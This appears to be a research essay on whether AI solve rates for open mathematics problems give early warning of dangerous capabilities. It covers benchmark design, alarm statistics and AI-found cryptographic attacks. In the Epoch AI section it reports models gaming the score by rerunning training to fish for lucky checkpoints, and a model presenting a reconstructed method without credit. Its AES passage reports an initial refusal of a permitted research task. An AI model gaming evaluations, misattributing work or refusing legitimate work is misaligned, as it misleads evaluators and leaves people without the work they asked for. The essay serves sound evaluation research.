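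*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, recently moved four problems out of its open set after people or AI systems had resolved them, and into a separate set for testing whether systems can rediscover known results. It does not reuse their identification numbers, so an evaluator could still reconstruct the original list. Bloom's website listed 700 open problems in December 2025 and 652 by the time he chose the set for FrontierMath Erdős. By then, AI systems had solved many of the site's obscure problems. The similarity between Astra's 3% on that set and the 2.5% AlphaProof Nexus scored a few months earlier therefore does not show that little had changed.

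Even a frozen set can become depleted. If evaluators drop solved problems for every model, in case later models have trained on the solutions, the remaining problems are the ones that were hardest for earlier systems.

An evaluator could instead divide the pool at random into batches and give each new generation of models a fresh one. If A and B each attempted a different batch of 250 problems from the example above, their expected scores would still be 10.8% and 18.4%. The evaluator would have about a two in three chance of detecting the difference. This would work only as long as other people didn't work on the unused batches, because they would probably solve the easiest problems first.

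### Related problems

The intervals above were calculated as if the problems were independent. If they come in groups of m related problems with correlation ρ within each group, the effective number of problems is, as before, the actual number divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the groups differ in size, m is the average group size, with each group weighted by its size.

Seven of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős concern Sidon sets. If the other 61 were unrelated, m would be (7 × 7 + 61 × 1) / 68, or about 1.6. A correlation of 0.1 would then give a design effect of 1.06, which is negligible. If the correlation were 1, meaning the seven are always either all solved or all unsolved, the design effect would be 1.6, and the 68 conjectures would be about as informative as 42 unrelated ones.

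The effect on a comparison could be much larger. Apart from the Hadwiger–Nelson conjectures, Bloom chose the problems so that solving one would not immediately solve another. But if a single insight did settle all seven Sidon problems, a model that found it and otherwise matched Astra would solve nine problems instead of two. McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.016 for seven new solves with none lost, so one insight would look like a significant rise in general ability. An evaluator should therefore also report how many distinct topics or arguments the solves involve.

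Large pools can have the same problem on a larger scale. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures in OEIS Open, or about 182, which alone makes m about 67. If the correlation among Sun's conjectures were just 0.05, the design effect would be 4.3 and the standard error for Opus 4.8 would rise from 2.1 to 4.3 points. The 0.05 is illustrative, and an evaluator would have to estimate the real correlation from the results.

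Some of the conjectures appear to be closely related. The four most expensive solves that Adamczewski lists are all proofs of conjectures by another contributor, Peter Bala. Three of those conjectures are the same statement applied to different sequences: for any prime p of at least 5, the terms in positions npʳ and npʳ⁻¹ leave the same remainder when divided by p³ʳ. In the AlphaProof Nexus sweep, two of the nine solved Erdős statements are parts of the same problem, and the system used the same kind of construction for both.

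### Successes without denominators

All of these corrections require knowing how many problems a system attempted, which announcements often leave out. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

When OpenAI announced ten results in August, it said that each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution (Willison, 2026). The same ten results could therefore come from very different solve rates. If OpenAI tried 20 problems at that price, it solved 50% of them, and each solve cost up to $4,000 including failures. If it tried 1,000, it solved 1%, and each solve cost up to $200,000.

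Collecting more announcements does not yield a usable solve rate. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used an AI model to read 32,944 mathematics preprints posted between March and August 2026. In papers where AI had made a substantive mathematical contribution, they found 717 records of named open problems. According to the papers' own descriptions, 510 of these (71%) were fully resolved. That is far above the rate of any sweep, because people seldom write papers about failed attempts. The 71% is still useful for studying what mathematicians publish.

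A fixed protocol like the one in FrontierMath Erdős answers most of Tao's complaints. Reporting every result on a list fixed in advance keeps failures from being hidden, a stated budget shows the cost, and a ban on human guidance makes clear that the AI did the work. The protocol doesn't show whether a solution was already in the literature, so evaluators also have to check that the problems are really open.

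Feng and colleagues had no control over the quality of the problems on Bloom's website, but they published their failures prominently, on Tao's advice. OpenAI's October release was also more open than its August one, but according to Leech and colleagues it included prompts for only ten of the proofs. They also note that OpenAI had reported a solve rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. The fall from 45% to 9% would be evidence that OpenAI's systems got worse only if it chose both sets of problems in the same way and gave the model similar budgets.

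### What a pool of obscure conjectures leaves unmeasured

Pools yield many solves partly because they contain many problems that few people have tried. Feng and colleagues concluded that the Erdős problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A 1981 paper answered Problem 1089 in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors realizing that Erdős had asked the question.

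The solves in OEIS Open vary more in the work they required, though each counts as one solve. In 2013, Sun conjectured an upper limit for every term of a sequence. A Claude model disproved this by showing that the term in position 550,172 exceeds the limit, which mostly took careful computation. A Claude model also proved a 2025 conjecture about remainders of square numbers by combining several tools from advanced number theory.

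A rising solve rate on such a pool shows that systems can apply known methods to more questions, more reliably or more cheaply. It doesn't show whether they can find the new ideas that heavily studied problems seem to need. GPT-5.5 solved 26% of OEIS Open and none of FrontierMath Erdős, the harder pool. The newer GPT-6 Astra then solved two of the FrontierMath Erdős problems. An early warning requires progress to appear on the easier pool first, as it did here, but one case can't establish how long the lead time usually is.

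Pools also don't measure the research done before there is a conjecture to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge this limit in their own test.

Adamczewski suggests that future pools could use language models to find conjectures that have received considerable attention, instead of screening out the famous ones. These problems would be solved less often, so the pool would have to be larger, but they are also scarcer. Bloom picked only 65 from his whole website.

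## Whether solving open mathematics foreshadows dangerous capabilities

A rising solve rate on one pool of conjectures may be an early sign of solves on a harder pool, but a company worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons needs warning of dangerous abilities outside mathematics. To use solve rates for this, the company has to assume that systems that solve open problems are becoming better researchers in general, and that better researchers will soon be able to do a particular kind of harm. It would get a false alarm from a system that is superb at proofs and poor at everything else, and it would miss a system that gains the dangerous ability without being good at open problems. Even if both assumptions hold, the solve rate is an early warning only if it rises before the dangerous ability appears.

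The inference is shortest for cryptography, where the dangerous work is itself mathematics.

### Cryptography

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), a team that included Leiden researchers designed it to resist attacks by quantum computers. In July 2026 it was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

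HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could use it in an attack, but nobody knew whether one could be found efficiently until Claude found one. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of computing steps needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports a running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of its appeal.

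This solve showed that an AI system could already find mathematical flaws that experts had missed, so it came too late to serve as a warning if that is the capability the company fears. If the company instead fears a system that breaks the cryptography people rely on, the solve was a warning, because nobody had deployed HAWK, though nobody knows how much notice it gave.

Earlier solves gave little notice of the HAWK attack. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. The first official AI solve on FrontierMath: Open Problems had come in March, two to four months earlier, and OpenAI had announced its unit distance counterexample on May 20, at most six weeks earlier. The Jacobian counterexample came in July, so anyone waiting for a Claude model to settle a famous conjecture would have had no warning before the attack.

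Failures could also have misled an evaluator. One who stopped after the first runs on AES would have missed Claude's ability to improve attacks on the cipher, which protects a large share of the world's data. The 128-bit version of AES scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers study weakened versions with fewer rounds. When Anthropic asked Claude to improve on the best attacks, Claude at first refused to engage because it thought this was impossible. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rebuilt its search procedure and, after more encouragement, made the best attack on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster.

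Cryptography does at least have graded scores. One is the number of rounds broken. A finer one is the resources the best attack needs, which can fall while the number of rounds stays the same. On LEA, a cipher for small devices, Claude's attack on 13 of the 24 rounds cut the number of encrypted messages required from 2⁹⁸ to under 2³⁰ and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Neither full LEA nor full AES is in danger. The seven-round AES attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, and the full cipher has three more rounds. A simple count would give HAWK and AES one solve each, although the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) called the two results "very different in quality".

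Anthropic and academic partners have compiled many ciphers into a test called CryptanalysisBench. An evaluator worried about cryptography would probably learn more from running that test on each new model than from counting the Erdős problems it solves.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

Other hazards are further from mathematics. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, an essay written before the solves of 2026, predicts that AI could be vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years while still doing most office jobs worse than people. The main reason is that mathematical answers can be checked easily and with certainty, so developers can train a model on enormous numbers of problems and reward each correct answer. Board games and video games had the same advantage, and AI became superhuman at them with relatively little research effort.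 Feedback on running a small business is slow, expensive and hard to interpret, and the essay suggests that collecting such feedback could delay progress on tasks of this kind by two to five years or more.

A model can make a thousand wrong attempts at a proof and lose only computing time, whereas a failed laboratory experiment uses up materials and perhaps weeks of work. Laboratory work also depends on tacit skill, which people acquire by practice and can't fully write down. According to the essay, a lack of formal results isn't what holds back research in most experimental sciences. A rise in the solve rate is therefore weak evidence that models can help develop biological weapons, except where it reflects better general reasoning.

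Some solves of open mathematics problems probably do foreshadow dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models that solve open problems are general-purpose models that also write software and read scientific papers, whereas game-playing systems could only play games. A solve by such a model is better evidence of wide ability than a solve by a specialized prover like AlphaProof. One reply to the essay suggests that methods for teaching models to check ordinary written proofs reliably may carry over to other work that is fairly easy to check, such as software engineering. The reply adds that automating the engineering side of AI research could by itself make AI progress about three times faster. This would matter because AI research is itself a hazard.

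### Does mathematics preview AI research?

Companies already use AI systems to help build the next ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* that AI could advance faster than people can measure its capabilities or develop safeguards.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI's rapid progress in mathematics will be repeated in AI development. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November, the speed of progress in mathematics had helped change his mind, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). AI systems went from barely coping with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

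The argument rests on a resemblance between mathematics and AI research. AI systems have done best at mathematics that takes persistence and skill at connecting ideas from different areas. Patel thinks much of AI research is like this, and gives as an example the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Many researchers knew about attention, its main ingredient, before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and one AI researcher argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities, and that AI companies need them less than mathematicians do, because a company wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why.

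Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the difficulty in AI research is in defining what to measure. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that good measures exist, including prediction error on unseen text, how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and the number of open mathematics problems it can solve. But if developers train their models to solve more open problems, the solve rate may rise faster than general ability, making it a less reliable early warning of other capabilities.

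Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a slower course. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion Patel hosted two weeks later, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI systems will set off an explosion in AI progress within three years by improving their own software, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put the chance of an explosion above 50%. They disagree about whether AI systems with a fixed supply of computing power and data could keep improving themselves long enough for the gains to become enormous.

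Solves of open problems do little to settle this. To move from 20% to 50%, Erdil would need evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't, because the odds would have to rise from 1:4 to 1:1. But the essay on superhuman mathematics predicted rapid progress on proofs even if AI did nothing to speed up AI research. If hundreds of solves are nearly as likely in either world, they should barely change Erdil's estimate.

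#### Direct evidence from inside the companies

Patel also cites more direct evidence. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, studied the company from inside. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

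If these figures are right, solves of open problems gave at best a short warning of faster AI research. The faster period METR found starts in October 2025, five months before the first official AI solve on Epoch AI's list, so some of the acceleration may have come before that solve. Claude's share of the work then grew in the same months that the famous solves appeared. The solves therefore look more like what Howe calls a nowcast than an early warning.

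### Epoch AI's test of AI research

An evaluator can also test research ability directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

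The score is a fraction:

score = improvement from the model's method / improvement from SDPO

GPT-5.6 Sol improved on a strong starting method by 15%. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5's improvement on the same method at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

A pass/fail test of whether a model matched SDPO would have recorded two failures, as FrontierMath Erdős did for the same two models. The graded score shows how far short they fell. If later models scored 30% and then 60%, an evaluator would see models improving before any of them matched the human method. Grading this way is possible because someone had already found a good answer, which isn't the case for an open problem.

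The graded score is also easier to inflate than a count of Lean proofs. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The best of ten equally good runs will score, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. Epoch AI's researchers had to find and exclude these gains by hand. They also had to decide how to score Sol's method, which slowed training considerably. It gets 35% on a generous reading, and the 15% comes from comparing methods after similar running times.

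The two models scored low on this test despite their strong results on OEIS Open Lite and, for Fable 5, on FrontierMath's research-level tier. This is evidence against a close link between ability in mathematics and ability in AI research, though only from one task. Newer models did better, probably because their training data included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO that it presented without credit. Even models that knew the method did not match the original result, so the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

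Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it let models run their own research without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked best all resembled published ones. Ord would expect this weakness. Patel could answer that much of the field has advanced by combining known ideas.

### Tasks that are hard to score

METR's November findings cover a wider range of work. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's mostly software tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows roughly tenfold a year.

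Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on tasks that require judgment too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

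Everyday work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths that benchmark scores imply with internal data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the implied lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If task lengths in real work grew at the pace METR measures, a 33-fold gap would take about 18 months to close, but Naam finds the gap is growing.

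A lag like this could make mathematics a useful early warning. If checkable tasks always improved first and messy research followed 18 months later, a company would have time to prepare. This works only if the lag is fairly stable and the dangerous work depends on the messy part of research. Patel argues that much of AI research doesn't depend on that part, because it has its own checkable measures.

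### What developers' safety assessments say

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in July, OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" under its thresholds for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. The same model solved none of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős. By OpenAI's classification, a company that had waited for a solve on that list before preparing for biological misuse would have had no warning. A test based on easier open problems might have given warning in time, but nobody had published one.

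We don't know whether any developer's safety framework or system card formally uses solved open problems as evidence about a capability threshold. Anthropic's announcement of the HAWK attack lists the Erdős problems, the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, and says that the same capabilities have applications in cryptography. But it is a research announcement and does not set a threshold.

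A developer who wanted to use solved problems as an early warning would first have to show that they tend to come before dangerous abilities, and there are few cases to learn from. If a chosen solve rate had an even chance of being reached before each dangerous ability, independently of the others, it would come before all three hazards in OpenAI's system card one time in eight by chance.

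## Setting a threshold for the alarm

A developer that uses solve rates as one of its warnings, despite the thin evidence, has to decide how many solves will make it act.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is one that goes off when the solve rate has not risen, and a miss is a rise that doesn't set off the alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and only more data can reduce both.

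Take an evaluator who wants to notice a rise in the solve rate from 1% to 5%, and who uses fresh problems for every test. If the expected number of solves is λ, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly x solves:

P(x) = e^(−λ) λˣ / x!

With 20 problems, λ is 0.2 at the old rate and 1 at the new one. If the alarm goes off at two solves, its chance of going off is 1 minus the chance of no solves or one:

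at 1%: 1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) = 1.8%

at 5%: 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1) = 26%

False alarms are rare, but the test misses the rise about three times in four. With 100 problems and an alarm at four solves, the false-alarm chance is almost the same, at 1.9%, but the chance of detecting the rise is 73%. At $300 per attempt, the larger test costs up to $30,000 instead of $6,000.

Whether four solves is the right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. A false alarm might delay a product and waste money on security. A miss might leave a dangerous model poorly guarded. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the rate has risen. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, then:

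expected cost = 0.9 × F × (false-alarm chance) + 0.1 × M × (chance of a miss)

The last column of the table shows when each threshold gives the lowest expected cost for a test of 100 problems.

| Alarm at | False-alarm chance | Chance of detection | Best if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 solve | 63% | 99% | 98 to 491 times as much as a false alarm |
| 2 solves | 26% | 96% | 20 to 98 times |
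| 3 solves | 8% | 88% | 4 to 20 times |
| 4 solves | 1.9% | 73% | 0.8 to 4 times |

Setting the alarm at four solves is a poor choice for a company that considers a miss ten times worse than a false alarm, even though that threshold would satisfy most statisticians.

These figures also assume that the evaluator knows the old rate. An estimate of 1% based on three solves in 300 attempts has a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 2.9%. If the old rate was really 2%, the chance of a false alarm at four solves would be 14%.

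### Adding up evidence over time

An evaluator who repeats the 100-problem test every month for a year has about a one in five chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing changes. With enough repetition, a false alarm is certain. Woodall, in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*, therefore recommends judging a monitoring scheme by its run length, the average time it takes to give an alarm. The run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change.

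Treating each month separately also wastes information. One solve in a batch of 20 means little, but one solve in each of four successive batches is a lot more than a 1% rate would normally produce. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps track of this. After each batch with x solves, the evaluator adds the following to a running total:

x × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

Here λ₀ and λ₁ are the expected solves per batch at the old and new rates. The expression is the logarithm of how many times more likely the result is at the new rate than at the old one. For batches of 20, λ₀ is 0.2 and λ₁ is 1, so ln(λ₁/λ₀) is 1.61 and λ₁ − λ₀ is 0.8. A batch with no solves lowers the total by 0.8, a batch with one raises it by 0.81, and a batch with two raises it by 2.42. The total never goes below zero, and the alarm goes off when it passes a limit, here set at 3.

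An invented series of ten batches shows how this works:

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 0.82 | 1.63 | 2.44 | 3.25 |

The alarm goes off at the tenth batch. No batch had two solves, so the earlier rule would never have given an alarm.

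Without the floor at zero, a long quiet period would build up a negative total, which health researchers call credit. After ten batches with no solves, the total would be −8. If every later batch had one solve, the alarm would go off after 14 of them instead of four.

The next table compares the two kinds of rule for batches of 20, assuming that the running total is at zero when the rate rises.

| Rule | Average batches to a false alarm at 1% | Average batches to detect 5% |
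|---|---|---|
| Two solves in one batch | 57 | 3.8 |
| Running total above 3 | 124 | 4.4 |
| Running total above 4.5 | about 640 | 6.4 |
| Three solves in one batch | about 870 | 12.5 |

Compared with waiting for two solves in one batch, a limit of 3 makes false alarms less than half as frequent and delays detection by less than one batch.

Hospitals face the same problem when monitoring rare deaths and complications. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker et al., 2017) compares several charts set to give roughly one false alarm per 14,400 patients when 1% of patients have a bad outcome. On average, the CUSUM detected a rise to 3% after 320 patients, while a chart of the rate in successive groups of 200 took 600. For a rise to 2%, the figures were 750 and 1,000. Even the CUSUM would be expensive for open problems, since 750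 attempts at $300 each cost $225,000.

Their CUSUM updates after every patient. *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (2008) also recommends updating after each case, rather than in batches, for rare health events. To detect a rise in the solve rate from 1% to 5%, a CUSUM would add 1.61 to its total for each solve and subtract 0.04 for each failure.

### Measuring the gap between solves

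When solves are rare, an evaluator can also track the number of attempts between solves. *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019) points out that this kind of measure gives a result as soon as an event happens, whereas a count of events has to wait for the end of the period. The evaluator should measure the gap in attempts rather than days, because the number of days also depends on how often people make attempts.

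One short gap between solves is weak evidence that the solve rate has risen. The next solve comes within two attempts 2% of the time at a solve rate of 1%, and 10% of the time at a rate of 5%, so an alarm based on one such gap would miss most rises to 5%. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (Fang, Khoo and Lee, 2013) describes charts that instead measure the total time taken by several events.

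For example, the alarm could go off if four solves arrive within 100 attempts. Each set of four solves then has the same 1.9% chance of a false alarm and 73% chance of detection as the earlier 100-problem test. At the old rate, four solves take 400 attempts on average, so false alarms are about four times rarer per attempt. But a rise that starts partway through a set may go unnoticed until the next one. According to Fang and colleagues, charts of this kind suit large changes, while a CUSUM of the gaps between solves detects small and moderate ones faster.

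An evaluator may also want to monitor an easy pool and a hard pool together. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (Parakulum and Li, 2025) presents a CUSUM for two streams that updates whenever an event occurs in either, so the evaluator would not have to wait for a solve in the hard pool to update the chart.

### Clusters and large numbers of charts

All these calculations treat solves as independent. If each new idea solves two problems, the chance of at least four solves in 100 problems at the old rate rises from 1.9% to 9%, while the chance of detecting a rise to 5% stays at about 71%. Woodall warns that this extra variation can cause many more false alarms, and notes that statisticians have not agreed on how best to correct for it. A simple precaution is to count all the solves that rest on one idea as a single solve.

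Running many charts also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent charts, each with a 1.9% false-alarm chance per round, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is 17%. Woodall sees no remedy except wider limits, which slow detection.

Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, studied a system that tracks deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at every acute hospital trust in England. Each chart covers one group at one trust, and the alarm threshold gives it a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. If all 154 trusts had a chart for every group, that would mean about 19 false alarms a year, out of roughly 90 alerts. In 69% of the alerts that the national regulator pursued, hospitals found care they could improve, and in 25% they found failings that might have affected patients. That is a fairly good record,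 though nobody knows how often a review without an alert would have found similar problems.

### Combining several weak signals

Solve rates by stratum, success on rungs and the cost of each solve may all change a little before any one of them changes enough to set off an alarm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that no single benchmark can show whether a model has crossed an intolerable level of risk, and recommends combining several evaluations in one probabilistic model.

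For open problems, the evaluator could use a hierarchical model, which assumes that one hidden ability, θ, affects every signal:

log-odds of a solve in a stratum = a × (θ − difficulty of the stratum) + group effect

log-odds of success on a rung = a × (θ − difficulty of the rung) + group effect

log of the cost per solve = c − d × θ + group effect

The evaluator estimates a, c and d from earlier models' results, then uses the new results to calculate the probability that θ has passed a chosen level, such as the level at which a model solves 5% of the hardest stratum. By the same reasoning as before, the company should act when this probability exceeds F / (F + M). If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is about 9%.

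The group effects account for what some signals share besides general ability. For instance, a model that got better at writing Lean would solve more problems in every stratum, succeed more often on the rungs and do both at lower cost, even if its mathematical ideas were no better.

Ignoring correlations between signals creates false confidence. Suppose four signals each rise by one standard error. Each would rise at least that much by chance 16% of the time. If the signals are independent, their sum is two standard errors above its usual value, and a rise that large happens by chance 2.3% of the time. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the same sum is 1.26 standard errors above usual, which happens by chance 10% of the time. An evaluator who set the alarm at this sum, wrongly assuming independence, would get more than four times as many false alarms as intended.

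*LearnLM* (2024), which compares AI tutors, used hierarchical regression to account for correlated ratings, since the same people judged each system several times. An evaluator of open problems has a harder task, because a handful of past models is too few to estimate the correlations well. It helps to include a signal that doesn't depend on Lean, such as referees' grades.

### What to fix before testing

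The limit of 3 on the running total means little unless the evaluator also fixes the rest of the procedure before seeing the results. An evaluator who can change the rules afterward can present almost any count as alarming or reassuring.

The evaluator should first define the problem set, including how they will draw fresh batches and what they will do with faulty problems. They should also specify which solves count. For example, according to its FrontierMath Erdős web page, Epoch AI counts only solves from official runs towards a model's score.

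The budget has to specify the prices used to calculate it. If Epoch AI had set an alarm at three solves, GPT-6 Astra would have triggered it at the stand-in prices but not at the actual prices.

The scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work for many hours, should also stay the same from one model to the next. Adamczewski and Bloom let models delegate work to copies of themselves and search an offline library. Neither feature had improved scores on OEIS Open, but they kept both because later models might make better use of them. An evaluator who changes the scaffold should rerun an older model with the new one, so that gains from better software aren't mistaken for gains in the model's capability.

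The evaluator can simply ban human help. An evaluator who allows some help should specify how much, and who will decide borderline cases like the M23 polynomial.

The response is the easiest part of an alarm to leave vague. When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan may include moving the threshold if the model still seems far from dangerous. That is sensible if the threshold was too low, but a company under commercial pressure could also move it to avoid acting on the alarm. This would be harder if the company stated in advance what evidence would justify a move and who must approve it.

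A fixed response also needs deadlines, because long delays would make even a very early alarm of little use. In the English hospital system, the median time from crossing the limit to sending a letter was 15 weeks, and hospitals' reviews of patient records took a median of one year.

Detection time also depends on the testing schedule. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. With one batch of 20 problems every three months, the running total would take about 13 months on average to detect a rise to 5%, so an evaluator on that schedule should run several batches each time.

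Monitoring should continue after an alarm, because a developer can't return its models to their earlier level of ability. *On sequential detection of a shift* modifies the CUSUM for such cases, so that later observations help show whether the alarm was real.

### Testing only released models

Developers often hold models back before releasing them. OpenAI announced ten results from Astra on August 1, before releasing the model. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. An evaluator who waited for the release would have measured an ability that OpenAI had been using for weeks or longer.

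Suppose a developer's newest internal model shows a rise in solve rate nine months before a dangerous ability appears in its internal models. With one batch of 20 problems a month, the running total takes 4.4 months on average to detect the rise, which leaves 4.6 months to prepare. If the evaluator gets each model three months late, that falls to 1.6 months. An internal model can be dangerous even before release, because someone could steal it or misuse it inside the company.

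Google requires its full assessment before a model's first external deployment, though its policy also provides for checks during development. For an early warning, the important date is when a model first becomes usable inside the company. Outside evaluators can test the model then only if the developer lets them.

### Should one solve be enough?

There is a serious case for skipping the significance test when the hazard is severe. The test protects researchers from announcing differences that don't exist. But for a company guarding against biological weapons, a miss could be irreversible, while a false alarm may cause only a few weeks' delay. Waiting for four solves may leave no time to prepare. One verified solve also proves that the ability exists, and in cryptography a single solve can itself be the harm.

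The strength of this argument depends on how often solves happen when nothing has changed. At a solve rate of 1%, a test of 100 problems produces at least one solve 63% of the time, so an alarm triggered by any solve would go off in most tests. Exactly one solve is evidence against a rise to 5%, because it is about 11 times as likely at 1% as at 5%. It would lower the evaluator's estimate of the probability of a rise from 10% to 1%. A company that considers a miss more than 98 times as bad as a false alarm should still act on that 1%, but because of the stakes, since the solve made a rise less likely. Above 491 times, it should act without waiting for the test, because even a result of no solves would not change the decision.

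One solve is much stronger evidence when earlier models had almost no chance of solving any of the problems. If the old solve rate was 0.01% per problem, a model no better than the earlier ones would solve at least one of 100 problems only about 1% of the time. But evaluators rarely know that a rate is so low, since even 300 straight failures rule out only rates above about 1%.

A reported solve may also be mistaken. SiliconANGLE (2026) recalls that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found solutions already in the literature. Even a genuine solve may be unrelated to the hazard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Righetti's argument that a model that passes a test for a dangerous ability is not necessarily dangerous, though one that fails is probably safe in that respect.

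Frequent alarms may also make people less likely to respond. Cecil and colleagues found that the hospital regulator pursued 79% of alerts when the trust had not had one for the same condition in the previous 12 months, but only 44% when it had. The regulator may have been right to do this, because repeated alerts led to findings of poor care less often. But a safety team that had investigated several harmless solves might also be less likely to investigate the next one.

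The company can avoid much of this conflict by setting one threshold for a preliminary check and another for the full response, such as delaying a release. If a miss does about as much harm as a false alarm that triggers the full response, the best threshold for that response is four solves in 100 problems. If an unnecessary check does a hundredth as much harm as that false alarm, the same calculation gives a threshold of one solve for the check. In the check, the company would confirm that the solution is new, repeat the attempt and test the model directly for the dangerous ability. If the direct test finds that ability, the company should tighten its security at once, regardless of the number of solves.
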